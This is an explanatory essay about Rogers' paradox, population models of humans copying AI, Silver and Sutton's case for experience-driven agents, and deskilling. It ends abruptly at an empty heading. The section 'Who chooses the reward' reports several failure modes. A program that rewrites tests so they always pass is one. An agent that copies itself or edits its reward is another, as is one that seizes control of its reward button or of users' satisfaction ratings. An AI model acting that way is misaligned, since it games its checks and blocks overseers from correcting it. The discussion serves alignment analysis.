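# Can AI systems' own experiments replace independent human exploration?

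## Learning by trying and learning by copying

People find out what works in two ways. In individual learning, they try or observe things for themselves, which takes effort and may fail. In social learning, they copy what others have already found, whether from a parent, a textbook, a stranger in a video or a chatbot. Copying usually takes less effort and is safer. But every copied technique started with someone trying it, and researchers who study cultural evolution (how knowledge and habits change as people pass them on) have asked for decades how much trying a population needs.

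A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, starts out as a social learner, trained on a vast amount of text that people wrote. People then learn from it. If asking an AI is easier than trying things themselves, fewer people may experiment, and the pool of knowledge that people and AI systems both draw on may stop improving. An optimistic reply is that people no longer have to experiment because AI systems now run experiments of their own. It helps to consider first an AI that only copies, to see what would have to be true for that reply to hold.

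### Why somebody has to try

The standard model comes from the anthropologist Alan Rogers, who used food as his example in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). A rat that meets an unfamiliar food can eat some and wait to see what happens. Rats are very good at this, and it has let them spread over much of the world, though they are occasionally poisoned. A rat that copies an elder's diet runs less risk of poison but never discovers a new food.

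Rogers then imagined a species in which some animals learn individually and the rest copy a member of the previous generation, while the environment changes from time to time. An individual learner's success doesn't depend on what the others do, but a copier's depends on it heavily. When copiers are rare, nearly every animal they copy has recently learned about the environment directly, so they get fairly fresh information without having to learn it themselves. When everyone copies, "no one is monitoring the environment", as Rogers put it, and the information gets older until it is worthless.

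In symbols: every animal has a baseline fitness $w$, the right behaviour adds $b$ and the wrong one subtracts it, individual learning uses up a fraction $c$ of the benefit, and $u$ is the chance per generation of a shock after which the environment may be in either of two states. An individual learner gets $w + b(1-c)$. If a share $p$ of the population copies, and copying is free, a copier gets

$$w + \frac{b(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}.$$

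Rogers drew his graph with $w = b = 1$, $c = 0.9$ and $u = 0.8$, so trying uses up most of its benefit and the environment changes often. Individual learners then have a fitness of 1.1. A lone copier has a fitness of 1.2, so copying spreads. If every animal copies, fitness falls to 1.0, the same as for blind guessing. The two strategies have equal fitness when about 56% of the animals copy, and selection pushes the population back to that point from either side. Every animal's fitness is then 1.1, the same as if copying had never appeared.

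This is Rogers' paradox. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, remark that it is paradoxical only in that it violates many researchers' intuitions. It is natural, though, to expect easy access to other people's knowledge to leave a population knowing more.

### The paradox with an AI in it

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, rebuilt the model with 1,000 simulated agents and then added an AI system. One behaviour is best at any moment, but it has a 0.01 probability of changing at each time step, which makes everyone's knowledge out of date. Agents with the best behaviour count as "adapted" and survive each step with probability 0.93, compared with 0.85 for the others. New agents replace those that die and inherit the survivors' way of learning, apart from rare mutations.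 Collins and colleagues use the share of agents that are adapted to measure how well the population collectively understands its world.

An agent's own trial works with probability 0.66, and a 5% penalty reduces this to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. If nobody can copy, the long-run share of adapted agents is 0.627 × 0.93, or about 0.58.

Now let agents copy a randomly chosen other agent for free. A copy succeeds whenever the other agent was adapted and the world has not changed in the meantime, which is 99% of the time. The adapted share stays at about 0.58, and the reason is the same break-even as in Rogers' graph:

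1. Suppose copying pays better than trying. Copiers then survive more often, their successors inherit the habit, and the share of copiers grows.
2. News of a change in the world enters the population only through agents who try things. With fewer of them, the news arrives later and more copies are stale, so copying pays less.
3. This goes on until copying pays exactly as much as trying. If copying spreads any further it becomes the worse strategy, and the population drifts back.
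4. The payoff of trying has not moved in all this. It was 0.627 × 0.93 at the start and it still is. Both groups now get that payoff, so the average is that payoff too.

(A careful reader of the paper may trip over one detail. Its formula for a copier's chance of success, 0.99 times the adapted share, comes to about 0.577 when everyone else is an individual learner. That is already below 0.627, so on the formula alone copying would never get going. The conclusion doesn't hang on this: if copying does not pay, hardly anyone copies, and the average again stays with the individual learners.)

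Collins and colleagues then add an AI whose chance of being right is set, at the end of every step, to the average of the whole population. This is a crude representation of a model trained on everything everyone wrote, and agents can consult it without penalty. Although the AI pools a thousand agents' knowledge, it is no more likely to identify the best current behaviour than a randomly chosen neighbour, whose chance of being right also equals the population's average. It also adds no new observations of the world. In the simulations, the average again failed to rise above the level of a population without copying. Collins and colleagues also made copying from people less reliable and increased its penalty, so that the AI looked better by comparison. This gave agents a reason to prefer the AI to their neighbours, but it supplied no new information, and the average did not change.

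*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) gives a cleaner derivation that is closer to how people use chatbots. People who need a fact can find it out themselves at a cost $c$ and be right, for a payoff of $1 - c$, or ask a model at almost no cost and be right with probability $a$, the model's accuracy. What they write down afterwards becomes training text for the next model. Both habits can coexist only if their payoffs are equal, so $a = 1 - c$. If finding out costs 0.3, accuracy settles at 70%, whatever the model's design. In Le's simulation, people gain at first, while the model is fresh and most of them still find things out themselves. As more people come to rely on the model, the training text fills with copies and the average payoff falls back to 0.7.

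The model also gives the amount of trying that has to go on. If a fraction $u$ of facts changes between one model and the next, and copying is otherwise perfect, the share of the training text that must come from people who found out for themselves is

$$f^* = \frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)}.$$

With 5% of facts changing and a cost of 0.3, the share needed is about 12%. It rises to about 32% for a model that repeats the majority answer in its training text, because the model keeps giving an old answer until the new one is more common. Even if no facts change, the share is above zero as long as copying loses some information.

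Le has not tested the equilibrium on real users, and the strict result, that nobody ends up better off, is fragile. It holds only if everyone faces the same cost of finding out and accepts answers without checking them. When Le let the costs vary evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff rose from 0.70 without the model to 0.84 with it, and the gains went to those with the highest costs. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, had already shown that a population escapes the paradox if its members copy first and try for themselves when the copy proves unsatisfactory. In Le's model, people who can check an answer at a cost of 0.05 reach an average payoff of about 0.93. The figure of 0.58 also depends on its set-up. With survival rates of 0.93 and 0.85, but in a population with age classes, Deffner and McElreath got adaptation above what individual learners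 reach alone, because death removes more of the badly adapted and the young copy the survivors.

These objections still allow a weaker claim, that copying spreads knowledge but something else has to introduce it. There is a small sign of the same pressure among AI systems. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) compared language models working alone with language models that could learn from one another, and some of the groups quickly settled on far fewer of the available options than the models working alone did.

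### What the replacement claim says

The argument so far does not require the one who tries things to be human. If an AI system could find out for itself what the best behaviour is, it would be an individual learner, and people who copied it would be copying what it had learned first-hand. Collins and colleagues also simulate this case, and the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton have argued that AI is moving in this direction.

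The replacement claim is that AI systems' own experiments make human exploration unnecessary, where exploration means trying options whose results are not yet known. The weak form of the claim covers some domains and needs only one example to be true, while the strong form covers all domains and is refuted by one counterexample. Most of the interesting disagreement is therefore about which domains need human trials.

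People may explore a field more slowly than machines and still find things the machines miss, so being slower does not make human exploration dispensable. Much depends on whether explorers are independent, meaning that their choices and errors are not copied from a source that other explorers share. If a thousand cooks each test a recipe idea from the same chatbot, they run a thousand trials but may all overlook the same alternatives. A thousand copies of one AI system could have the same problem.

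### Proposing, undergoing, judging

Rogers' rat picks a food, eats it, and notices whether it falls ill, all on its own. When AI systems are involved, different parties can propose a trial, undergo or run it, and judge the result. AI systems might therefore be able to replace humans in one of these jobs but not in another.

An AI system can propose code for a faster way to sort a long list. A computer can then run the code on a million lists, while a short program checks that every list came out in order and a clock measures the time. This kind of checking procedure is called a verifier. It decides automatically whether an answer passes, as a test suite does for code or a proof checker does for mathematics. The ground truth is what ultimately determines whether an answer is right. Here it consists of the order of the items and the measured time, which don't depend on anyone's opinion.

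This is also the setting in which reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, works most simply. The system writes a version of the code, the verifier and the clock produce a score that serves as the reward, and training makes choices like those in the higher-scoring versions more likely. The system can repeat this as often as the computing budget allows. People may still have chosen the problem and written the verifier, and the verifier can be faulty. For example, code that sorts all the test lists may fail on one that nobody thought to include. But a later check can expose that fault without relying on anyone's subjective judgment.

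An AI system can propose a new dish, perhaps a pairing of ingredients that no cookbook contains, and in principle a robot can cook it. But if the question is whether people enjoy the dish, people have to taste it, and their responses settle the matter. This is a human ground truth, one that consists in how people respond, feel or would judge. Engineers can train a model on people's past ratings to predict how they would rate something new, and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Such a reward model can rule out plenty of bad ideas. But its information comes from what people have already eaten and said, so relying on it is again social learning, which is weak when the dish is unlike anything before it or when tastes have changed.

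*Shared worlds, shared minds*, a paper about AI systems that learn in physical and social settings, draws a related distinction between the physical world, which sets hard constraints for everybody, and learning among people, which also means calibrating one's understanding against other minds. Both can matter for the same dish. A laboratory test can show whether it contains a known poison without any rat or person falling ill, but the test can't settle whether the dish is good to eat. Cooking, science and medicine are therefore too broad for a single answer about whether AI experiments can replace human exploration. In each case one has to ask which question the trial is meant to answer and what would settle it.

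## The argument that AI systems can learn from their own experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will soon learn mainly by acting and observing the results, rather than from what people have written. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and Silver played a central part in developing AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind programs that mastered Go and chess. Their short book chapter presents no new experiments, so the strength of their case depends on their reasoning.

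### From human data to experience

The argument starts with Silver and Sutton's belief that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They also write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figures for either claim. The rest of the argument can hold without these claims. In Le's model, accuracy stalls for lack of fresh observations even though text never runs short.

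Even with unlimited human text, a system that only reproduced it would not produce a theorem that nobody has proved. Silver and Sutton imagine AIs trained on human thought from different periods. An AI trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and running experiments, and an AI that can't test anything would be stuck with the views of the period it was trained on.

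The claim that imitation cannot go beyond human knowledge is too strong as a flat rule, and the essay qualifies it with "likely". A model that has read both medicine and metallurgy may combine two facts that no person has ever combined, but it has no way of finding out whether the combination works. Sutton made a similar point, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, when he argued that generative AI imitates well but is incapable of real discovery because it can't evaluate its own outputs.

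Silver and Sutton propose that agents, which are AI systems that act, observe the result and act again, learn from data they generate themselves. They argue that this data gets better as the agent does. Two beginners at chess mostly see positions that follow from beginners' blunders. As they improve, they reach positions that only good players reach, and they can learn more from these. A fixed procedure for generating training examples doesn't improve with the learner, so a strong learner soon outgrows it. The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

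Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue against relying on manufactured examples, usually called synthetic data, in the Sequoia interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton calls it "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. To produce useful synthetic data for it, people would first have to understand how echolocating flight works, so the drone could learn only what human experts had already worked out, whereas it could learn without them by flying and listening. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulators and keep correcting them whenever the real road turns out differently, and he asked why the agent couldn't do the correcting. Javed thereby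 concedes that simulation works, but on his account the individual learners in the self-driving case are the engineers who compare the simulator with the road.

An agent needs to run for long enough to learn in this way. A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "streams" of experience that last for months or years, and to pursue goals over similar periods. One of their examples is a health agent that follows a user's sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjusts its advice to the trends. Over that time, a step can be worthwhile even if it has no immediate benefit or does some harm at first, as the early weeks of a training programme might. The agent can also build a world model, which is a learned predictor of the consequences of its actions. It might predict how joining a gym would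 change the user's heart rate, compare the prediction with what happened, and correct the model. The agent could also use prediction errors to detect when the world has changed.

Silver and Sutton conclude from these steps that experience will eventually exceed human data in quantity and quality, and that agents will surpass every human "in many domains". The pace must vary a great deal between domains. AlphaProof could generate 100 million proofs because checking one requires only a computer, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Silver and Sutton themselves mention drug development as something that may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

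Their conclusion is also more modest than the replacement claim, since they describe AI systems becoming explorers but don't say that people can stop exploring. The replacement claim requires the further assumption that AI systems can find out by trying anything that people can. The essay's account of rewards is the best place to check whether that assumption is plausible.

### Rewards from the environment

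Developers often train language models on the opinions of human raters. A rater picks the better of two answers, or an expert decides whether a proposed experiment is a good idea. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, because the rater decides before anyone has seen the consequences. It limits what the model can learn. If the model finds a strategy that is better than the rater realises, the rater marks it down and training makes it rarer.

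A grounded reward depends on what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. A language tutor's reward might be the pupil's exam results, and the reward for an agent working on global warming might be measured carbon dioxide levels. A strategy that looks foolish to experts can still earn a high reward if it works.

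In a less straightforward example, they suggest that an agent looking for a stronger material could take its reward from a materials simulator that reports tensile strength or stiffness. This reward is grounded in the essay's sense because it depends on consequences, but those consequences are simulated by a program that people wrote from what they already knew about materials. The agent can use the program to find combinations that nobody had thought of where the program is right, but it will also learn any mistakes people built into it, and only a test on a real sample can correct those.

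A measured signal is also a poor substitute for a goal. Nobody wants an assistant that cares about step counts and nothing else. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a scheme with two levels, in which a user's feedback tunes a reward that the system builds from measurements. They describe it in words, but it is easy to write down. Let $x_t$ be the measurements at time $t$, $g$ the goal that the user has stated, and $r_\theta$ a reward function with adjustable settings $\theta$. At the lower level, the agent looks for the way of acting, $\pi$, that brings the most reward over time. At the upper level, the system adjusts $\theta$ so that the resulting behaviour gets the best feedback $F$ from the user:

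$$\max_\theta F(\pi_\theta), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\theta(x_t, g)\Big].$$

Suppose the user says "improve my fitness" and the reward function initially gives most of the credit for steps walked. Over some weeks, the agent learns from wristband readings, without anyone's opinion, which suggestions get this user to walk more. When the user reports being exhausted, the system shifts weight from steps to sleep, and the agent continues learning under the new reward. The scheme is attractive because a small amount of human data, in this case a few remarks, guides learning from thousands of measurements that require no human judgment.

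The amounts can be misleading, though. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that the user's feedback may be seen as the agent's overall objective, and the measured reward as something the system constructs to serve it. On that reading, the person still judges whether the whole exercise has succeeded, while the system has taken over the many small judgments along the way.

### When an AI system counts as an individual learner

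An AI system can take the place of Rogers' individual learners if it meets three conditions:

- It receives signals that did not pass through human records. Otherwise an error that everybody has written down will look like the truth.
- It notices when the world changes.
- It revises what it inherited. A system that detects a change but keeps giving the old answer is no help to the people who copy it.

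A model trained on text alone meets none of them. Other people made all the observations in its training data. The model reflects a change only after people have noticed it and written about it, and a developer has trained a new version. Collins and colleagues simulated this kind of AI first.

There is some disagreement about whether today's chatbots learn as they go. When Huang suggested in the Sequoia interview that they remember things about their users and adapt within a conversation, Sutton answered that "the weights never change", referring to the numbers set during training. The essay he wrote with Silver uses a more lenient standard, with a footnote that counts adaptation by any means, including adaptation to feedback that is only in the text the model is currently working on. The lenient standard seems right for someone who copies the answer, since it makes no difference to them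 where the system stored an update. But a correction made in one user's conversation doesn't reach other users unless it is added to a shared memory or used in the next round of training.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. It gets its signals first-hand, because the rules decide who won, and it has no inherited strategies to revise. It also has little need to notice change, because the rules of chess and Go stay the same. In Rogers' terms, the chance of a shock is zero, so a discovery never goes out of date and copiers can rely on it indefinitely. Self-play is therefore a good example for the weak form of the replacement claim, but a poor guide to fields where the facts keep changing.

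A language model trained against a verifier first learns to copy human text, and then a program marks its attempts at thousands of problems. How far the model learns from its own experience in this second stage depends on how the program marks them. If the program runs the model's code and records whether it crashes, the model gets new information about how a computer behaves. If the program compares the model's answer with an answer key that experts wrote, the feedback still comes from a human record, and the model will learn the experts' mistakes too. Silver and Sutton make the same criticism of training models to match expert answers.

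With the right kind of verifier, the model can revise what it learned from people, because training weakens habits it picked up from human programmers when those habits produce failing code. This happens only for tasks that have a verifier, and it stops when training stops. If an update to a widely used software library breaks a technique the day after training ends, the model will keep recommending the technique until someone lets it run the code again.

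The clearest individual learner of the four is an agent with access to a laboratory. Silver and Sutton imagine one that operates a robotic arm and runs experiments on its own. Its measurements come from the material itself, so they can contradict everything in the literature. It can find out that something has changed if it keeps repeating measurements it thinks it already understands, though this costs money and may look wasteful. Whether it revises its inherited beliefs depends on how people built it. A fixed language model that writes results into a notebook and reads them before planning the next experiment would pass the essay's lenient test but fail Sutton's strict one. Its choice of what to try would also still come largely from the human writing it learned from. Silver and Sutton recognise this when they write that strong priors from human data have reduced the reliance on exploration.

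So an AI system can be an individual learner on one subject and a copier on another. For example, a model may learn which code runs by running it, but learn only second-hand which programs people find pleasant to use.

### The cake

Silver and Sutton point out that people are part of an agent's environment and can supply grounded rewards, as instruments can. A user might report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they were after exercise, or how bad a headache was, and the agent could use these reports to improve its recipes, fitness plans or recommended medication. In another footnote, Silver and Sutton add that learning from experience can overlap with learning from people. Everything a dog knows comes from what has happened to it, and that includes its dealings with humans.

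This is consistent with the rest of the essay, which distinguishes mainly between judgments people make before seeing a result and those they make after. An expert who reads a recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence. Both judgments come from people, but only the eater can show that the expert was wrong.

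The cake example, however, makes the essay weak support for the strong form of the replacement claim. The agent has taken over only the proposing, while a person still eats the cake, judges it and bears the risk. A poor cake does little harm, but a user who tries one recommended headache remedy after another bears the same burdens as an individual learner, even if the machine chose the remedies. Silver and Sutton's list of possible reward signals also includes hunger, likes, sales, visits and pleasure or pain, alongside distance, speed and energy consumption. Many of these depend on what people feel or choose.

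A defender of the strong form could say that tasting a cake on request isn't exploration, because the taster only measures the result, as a thermometer would, and whoever decides what to bake does the exploring. This argument has some merit, since people who taste only what an AI system gives them may never try anything it hasn't come up with. But it changes the claim, because if people have to eat the cakes, human trials are still necessary and only the human choice of trials is not.

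The other option is to predict the eater's response instead of asking for it, but Sutton gives a reason to doubt that this would work. In the Sequoia interview, he gives what is going on in other people's minds as an example of something synthetic data can't supply, and adds that "other people's minds matter to us". He was thinking of the investors in front of him. His remedy would be to keep interacting with people, which the cake example also supports.

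### Who chooses the reward

An agent that learns from consequences needs someone to decide which consequences count. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that Silver and Sutton have no workable way to decide this. Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents good aims, agrees with them that agents will become superhuman by learning from experience, but he objects to their two-level reward. He says that nobody, himself included, knows what code to write to make a very capable agent try to do a particular thing.

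He describes two ways such an agent can go wrong. In specification gaming, the reward function gives reward for something the programmer didn't want. For instance, an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners collected points by spinning in circles instead of finishing the course. A program that earns points for passing tests may replace the tests with code that always reports a pass.

Goal misgeneralisation is subtler. An agent considering a plan can't consult the actual reward, because it hasn't carried out the plan yet. It relies on a learned estimate of how good the outcome would be, which may be far from the actual reward if the plan is unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes gives the example of addictive drugs. Taking one would feel very rewarding, but many people avoid them because they expect to dislike becoming addicted, and some addicts take medicines that block the pleasure.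 These choices are sensible from the person's point of view, but whoever designed the reward would see an agent that has rejected the reward and rewritten it.

Developers today deal with such problems by trial and error. They watch what the agent does, change the reward or the training environment, and run it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while. When a reader raised the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, he predicted that companies would soon fix it without any new ideas. But trial and error works only if developers can still correct a mistake after it happens. If the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function, it is too late to correct the reward.

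The two-level scheme also corrects the agent after the fact, so the objection applies to it too. Asking users how satisfied they are gives the agent a reason to secure favourable reports, whether or not it serves them well. In the discussion below his post, Byrnes imagines an agent that is rewarded when a red button on a wall is pressed. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and will seize control of the button if it can. An agent rewarded for satisfaction ratings could try to control them in the same way.

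Silver and Sutton's essay offers a partial answer. They write that an agent could recognise signs of human concern or distress and change its behaviour, and that the system could revise a reward for making paperclips long before the paperclips had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set one another goals and adjust them when someone exploits them, and they concede that it guarantees nothing. Byrnes objects that the agent would have to want to be corrected, which he sees as the whole difficulty. He doesn't think the problem is insoluble, because some very capable people have good values, and he takes this as a sign that a suitable reward function probably exists.

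AI systems can discover things from their own experience, but the reward they learn from affects what they discover. An agent finds out how to raise its reward, which is useful to people only as far as the reward tracks what they wanted to know. A reward from a proof checker tracks this closely. With a goal like "improve my fitness", the user can be miserable even though every measurement looks excellent, and someone has to notice this.

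### Two companies

Both men have since started companies to build such agents. Silver left Google DeepMind for Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. By September, the company had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, four of them from DeepMind. One of the four, Junhyuk Oh, will run its reinforcement learning work. In 2025, he was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn describes the company's funding, staff and a deal for computing power, but doesn't report any results yet.

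Ineffable's stated aim goes well beyond the essay. According to the company's description of itself in Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, it wants to create a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. Sequoia, one of its investors, promises "No pre-training. No imitation" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, and describes an agent that learns only from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". By contrast, AlphaProof, the essay's main example, started from human proofs. An investor's announcement is weak evidence of what the engineers will do, but the stated aim of discovering "all knowledge" matches the strong form.

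Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. They assume that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, which it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. They call this the big world hypothesis. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab is in its earliest stages and plans to develop algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, with the distant goal of a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts.

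Sutton had already outlined a design in a NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*. Every component of the agent keeps learning, so everything it knows remains open to revision. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, sets itself the task of producing it, learns how to do so, learns to predict what else will happen when it does, and uses these predictions to plan. It repeats this continually, so it would keep forming new concepts for as long as it runs. On paper, such an agent meets the conditions for an individual learner better than any system that stops learning once its developers release it.

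Sutton is less hostile to human knowledge than Ineffable's investor. He told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects future robots to start as copies of earlier robots instead of learning everything afresh. He is far more suspicious of artificial worlds, because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed wants agents to use simulators, but only ones that they have learned from their own experience and can correct. A superlearner "in a world built to teach it" could discover only what follows from what the builders put there. That includes everything about which moves win in Go, but only as much about chemistry as the builders understood, so to learn more, an agent has to mix real chemicals and wait for them to react.

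## What population models predict when the AI also explores

In Collins and colleagues' first simulations, the AI could only average what people already knew, and it left the population no better informed than one without copying. In their next version, the AI can also explore, so at each step it either adopts the population's average or tries to find the best current behaviour itself. Its attempts succeed with probability $(1-c)z$, where the penalty $c$ lowers the base probability $z$. People's own trials still succeed with probability 0.627.

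### When copying the AI pays

Collins and colleagues varied the AI's success rate and the penalty for each attempt it made, and measured the share of people who were adapted. When the penalty was low and the attempts usually succeeded, this share rose substantially, even if nobody checked the AI's answers. When the penalty was low but the attempts often failed, the share fell unless people checked the answers. A low penalty makes an unreliable AI more harmful because the AI then makes more attempts of its own, and each failed attempt replaces an answer it could have copied from people.

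A simple comparison gives a rough break-even point. People do better by copying what the AI found than by trying for themselves if

$$(1-c)z > 0.627.$$

This rule simplifies the simulation by ignoring the steps at which the AI copies people and the small chance that the world changes before anyone uses the answer. Under this rule, an AI that succeeds exactly as often as a person, at the same cost, gives people who copy it no advantage. An AI with a success rate of 0.9 and a cost of 0.05 gives them a 0.855 chance of being right. If everyone copied it, about 80% of the population would be adapted (0.855 times 0.93, the survival rate of adapted people), compared with 58% if everyone tried for themselves.

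In Rogers' paradox, copying becomes less useful as it spreads, but this doesn't happen if the AI observes the world directly. Its answers stay equally up to date however many people copy them, so the population doesn't return to 58%. Everyone could stop trying things and still be better informed than a population of individual learners. Within this model, any AI that is comfortably above the break-even point and keeps experimenting can replace independent human exploration.

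The harm from an unreliable AI is harder to explain. People who copy a bad AI should do worse than people who try, so trying should spread until the average is back at 58%. Collins and colleagues don't say why the average stays below that. Part of the reason may be that the simulated people never compare their options. A way of learning becomes rarer only because its users die slightly sooner. Someone who copies an AI that is right half the time survives a step with probability 0.89, compared with 0.90 for someone who tries. Real people can abandon a bad adviser faster, if they can tell the advice is bad.

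### Checking the answer

A person who checks makes an attempt of their own only if the AI's answer fails. If the AI is right with probability $a$, this person succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-a)(1-0.627).$$

With an AI that is right half the time, that comes to 0.81, better than either source alone. With an AI that is never right, the person is still at 0.627, so a bad AI can waste their time but can't leave them worse informed. The formula assumes that people recognise a wrong answer immediately and without effort, which is realistic for a bread recipe but not for a diet whose effects take twenty years to appear.

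To help, the check has to come after the AI answers. Collins and colleagues also simulated an AI that only copies, with a rule that made it unavailable whenever its expected accuracy was below that of a person's own attempt. People relied on the AI much less, but the long-run share of adapted people didn't change.

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, found a similar contrast with real people. They let 80 participants answer maths questions themselves or hand them over, for a fee in points, to a language model or to a simulated person of average ability. Participants who handed over a question had to accept the answer. They got 58% right, slightly less than the 60% that people in a pilot study got without help. Participants did better in a version where they could override the answer. The language model was Llama 3, from 2024, which was worse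 than the participants at everything except college maths, so these percentages don't show how much today's systems would help. But the experiment suggests that people are poor at deciding in advance when to rely on an AI system.

Bhatt and colleagues also extended the simulation to three AI systems, all of which learn only from people. When people had no guidance on whom to copy, 57.8% of the population was adapted. The share rose to 92.6% with a coordinator that tracks how well every person and AI system is doing and tells each person how to learn and from whom, even though none of the AI systems explored. A population can therefore benefit greatly from knowing which of its members are currently right. But the coordinator needs reliable information about who is succeeding, which is hard to get in many fields.

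### Losing the ability to try

In the models so far, people who have copied for years can still try things as well as they ever could. Collins and colleagues dropped this assumption in another set of simulations, where each use of the AI multiplies a person's own success rate by 0.9. After ten uses, a success rate of 0.627 falls to about 0.22.

This loss of ability matters little while the AI works well. If the AI is right 85.5% of the time and people check its answers, someone with their full ability succeeds about 95% of the time, and someone who has used the AI ten times succeeds about 89%. But if the AI fails, perhaps because the world has changed in a way it can't detect or because its owner has switched it off, the first person's success rate falls to 62.7% and the second's to 22%. A population that stopped exploring because the AI was better at it therefore can't simply go back to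 exploring as well as it did before.

Deskilling also lowers the accuracy at which copying the AI becomes worthwhile. Someone whose own trials work with probability 0.627 does better without an AI that is right half the time. After three uses, that person's own success rate falls to 0.46, and copying the same AI becomes the better choice. So people who start using a mediocre AI for convenience may soon have good reason to continue, even though they would have been better off without it.

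In the simulations, the AI learned from people, so a decline in their knowledge also made the AI worse. The population ended up below the level it had reached with checking but no deskilling. It did much better when people could also learn from other people, which took more resources but didn't weaken their own ability. The population moved towards human teachers and kept a high level of understanding. In a third variant, the population started in the poor state, eventually stopped using the AI and recovered.

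The recovery is less reassuring than it looks because the model assumes that new people don't need to be taught. A person's ability can only fall in the model's formula, so the improvement presumably comes from these new people, who arrive with their full ability and replace about a tenth of the population at each step. A trainee surgeon, however, needs experienced surgeons to learn from, and there may be none left if the whole profession has relied on a machine for a generation.

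The 0.9 figure is assumed, not measured, but the mechanism doesn't depend on this particular model. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models workers who move between a high-skill and a low-skill state depending on how much they practise. Better AI assistance benefits every worker at a given skill level, but under some conditions it also moves so many workers into the low-skill state that average welfare falls. Without skill loss, unreliable assistance didn't produce this pattern.

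The risk of deskilling is a reason for people to keep exploring even where an AI system does it better, just as pilots practise flying by hand. This is a weaker reason than needing their discoveries, and it might be enough for a few people to keep the skill.

### Knowledge as a by-product

In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, a person either knows the best behaviour or doesn't. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, instead distinguish two kinds of knowledge that people need together. General knowledge is useful to everybody, such as how bonds and shares work or what causes a disease. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as when an investor will need the money or which symptoms a patient has. The paper's model is purely theoretical, with no numbers estimated from data.

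People in the model make an effort to learn so they can handle their own case well, and that effort also adds a little to general knowledge. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets her own system working again. If she writes up what she found, thousands of others can use it, but she gets almost nothing for the write-up. Economists call such an effect on others an externality, and here it means people learn less than would be best for everyone.

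When an AI system starts giving each person accurate advice about their own case, learning becomes less worthwhile, so people put less effort into it. Nobody is worse off at first, because people cut back only as far as the advice makes up for it. But general knowledge was a by-product of that effort, so it shrinks too.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision $X$, which is one divided by the variance of the community's estimate. A higher precision means a smaller typical error. In each period, people's effort adds a signal with precision $h$. Then the world moves on, which adds a variance $d$, called the drift. The precision in the next period, $X'$, satisfies

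$$\frac{1}{X'} = \frac{1}{X+h} + d.$$

Whether general knowledge shrinks or disappears depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. When general knowledge $X$ is close to zero, people need to add a signal of about $dX^2$ to keep it from falling. But learning about one's own case brings very little benefit then, so people make less effort. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%, effort shrinks faster than $X^2$ and the remaining knowledge disappears, an outcome Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

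With such responsive people, a community that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it as long as the AI's advice is not too accurate. Above a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses no matter how much the community starts with. With less responsive people, general knowledge settles at a positive level, but this level falls as the advice becomes more accurate. In both cases, a moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the long run than a very accurate one.

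Collapse is a disaster in the model only because context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind a doctor who sees the symptoms clearly but doesn't understand the disease. The assumption makes sense for the doctor, but a patient can take the right pill on an AI system's advice and recover without knowing any pharmacology, as long as the system has the pharmacology right. The system would then have to keep its own general knowledge up to date, which only people can do in the main model.

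### When the AI adds to general knowledge

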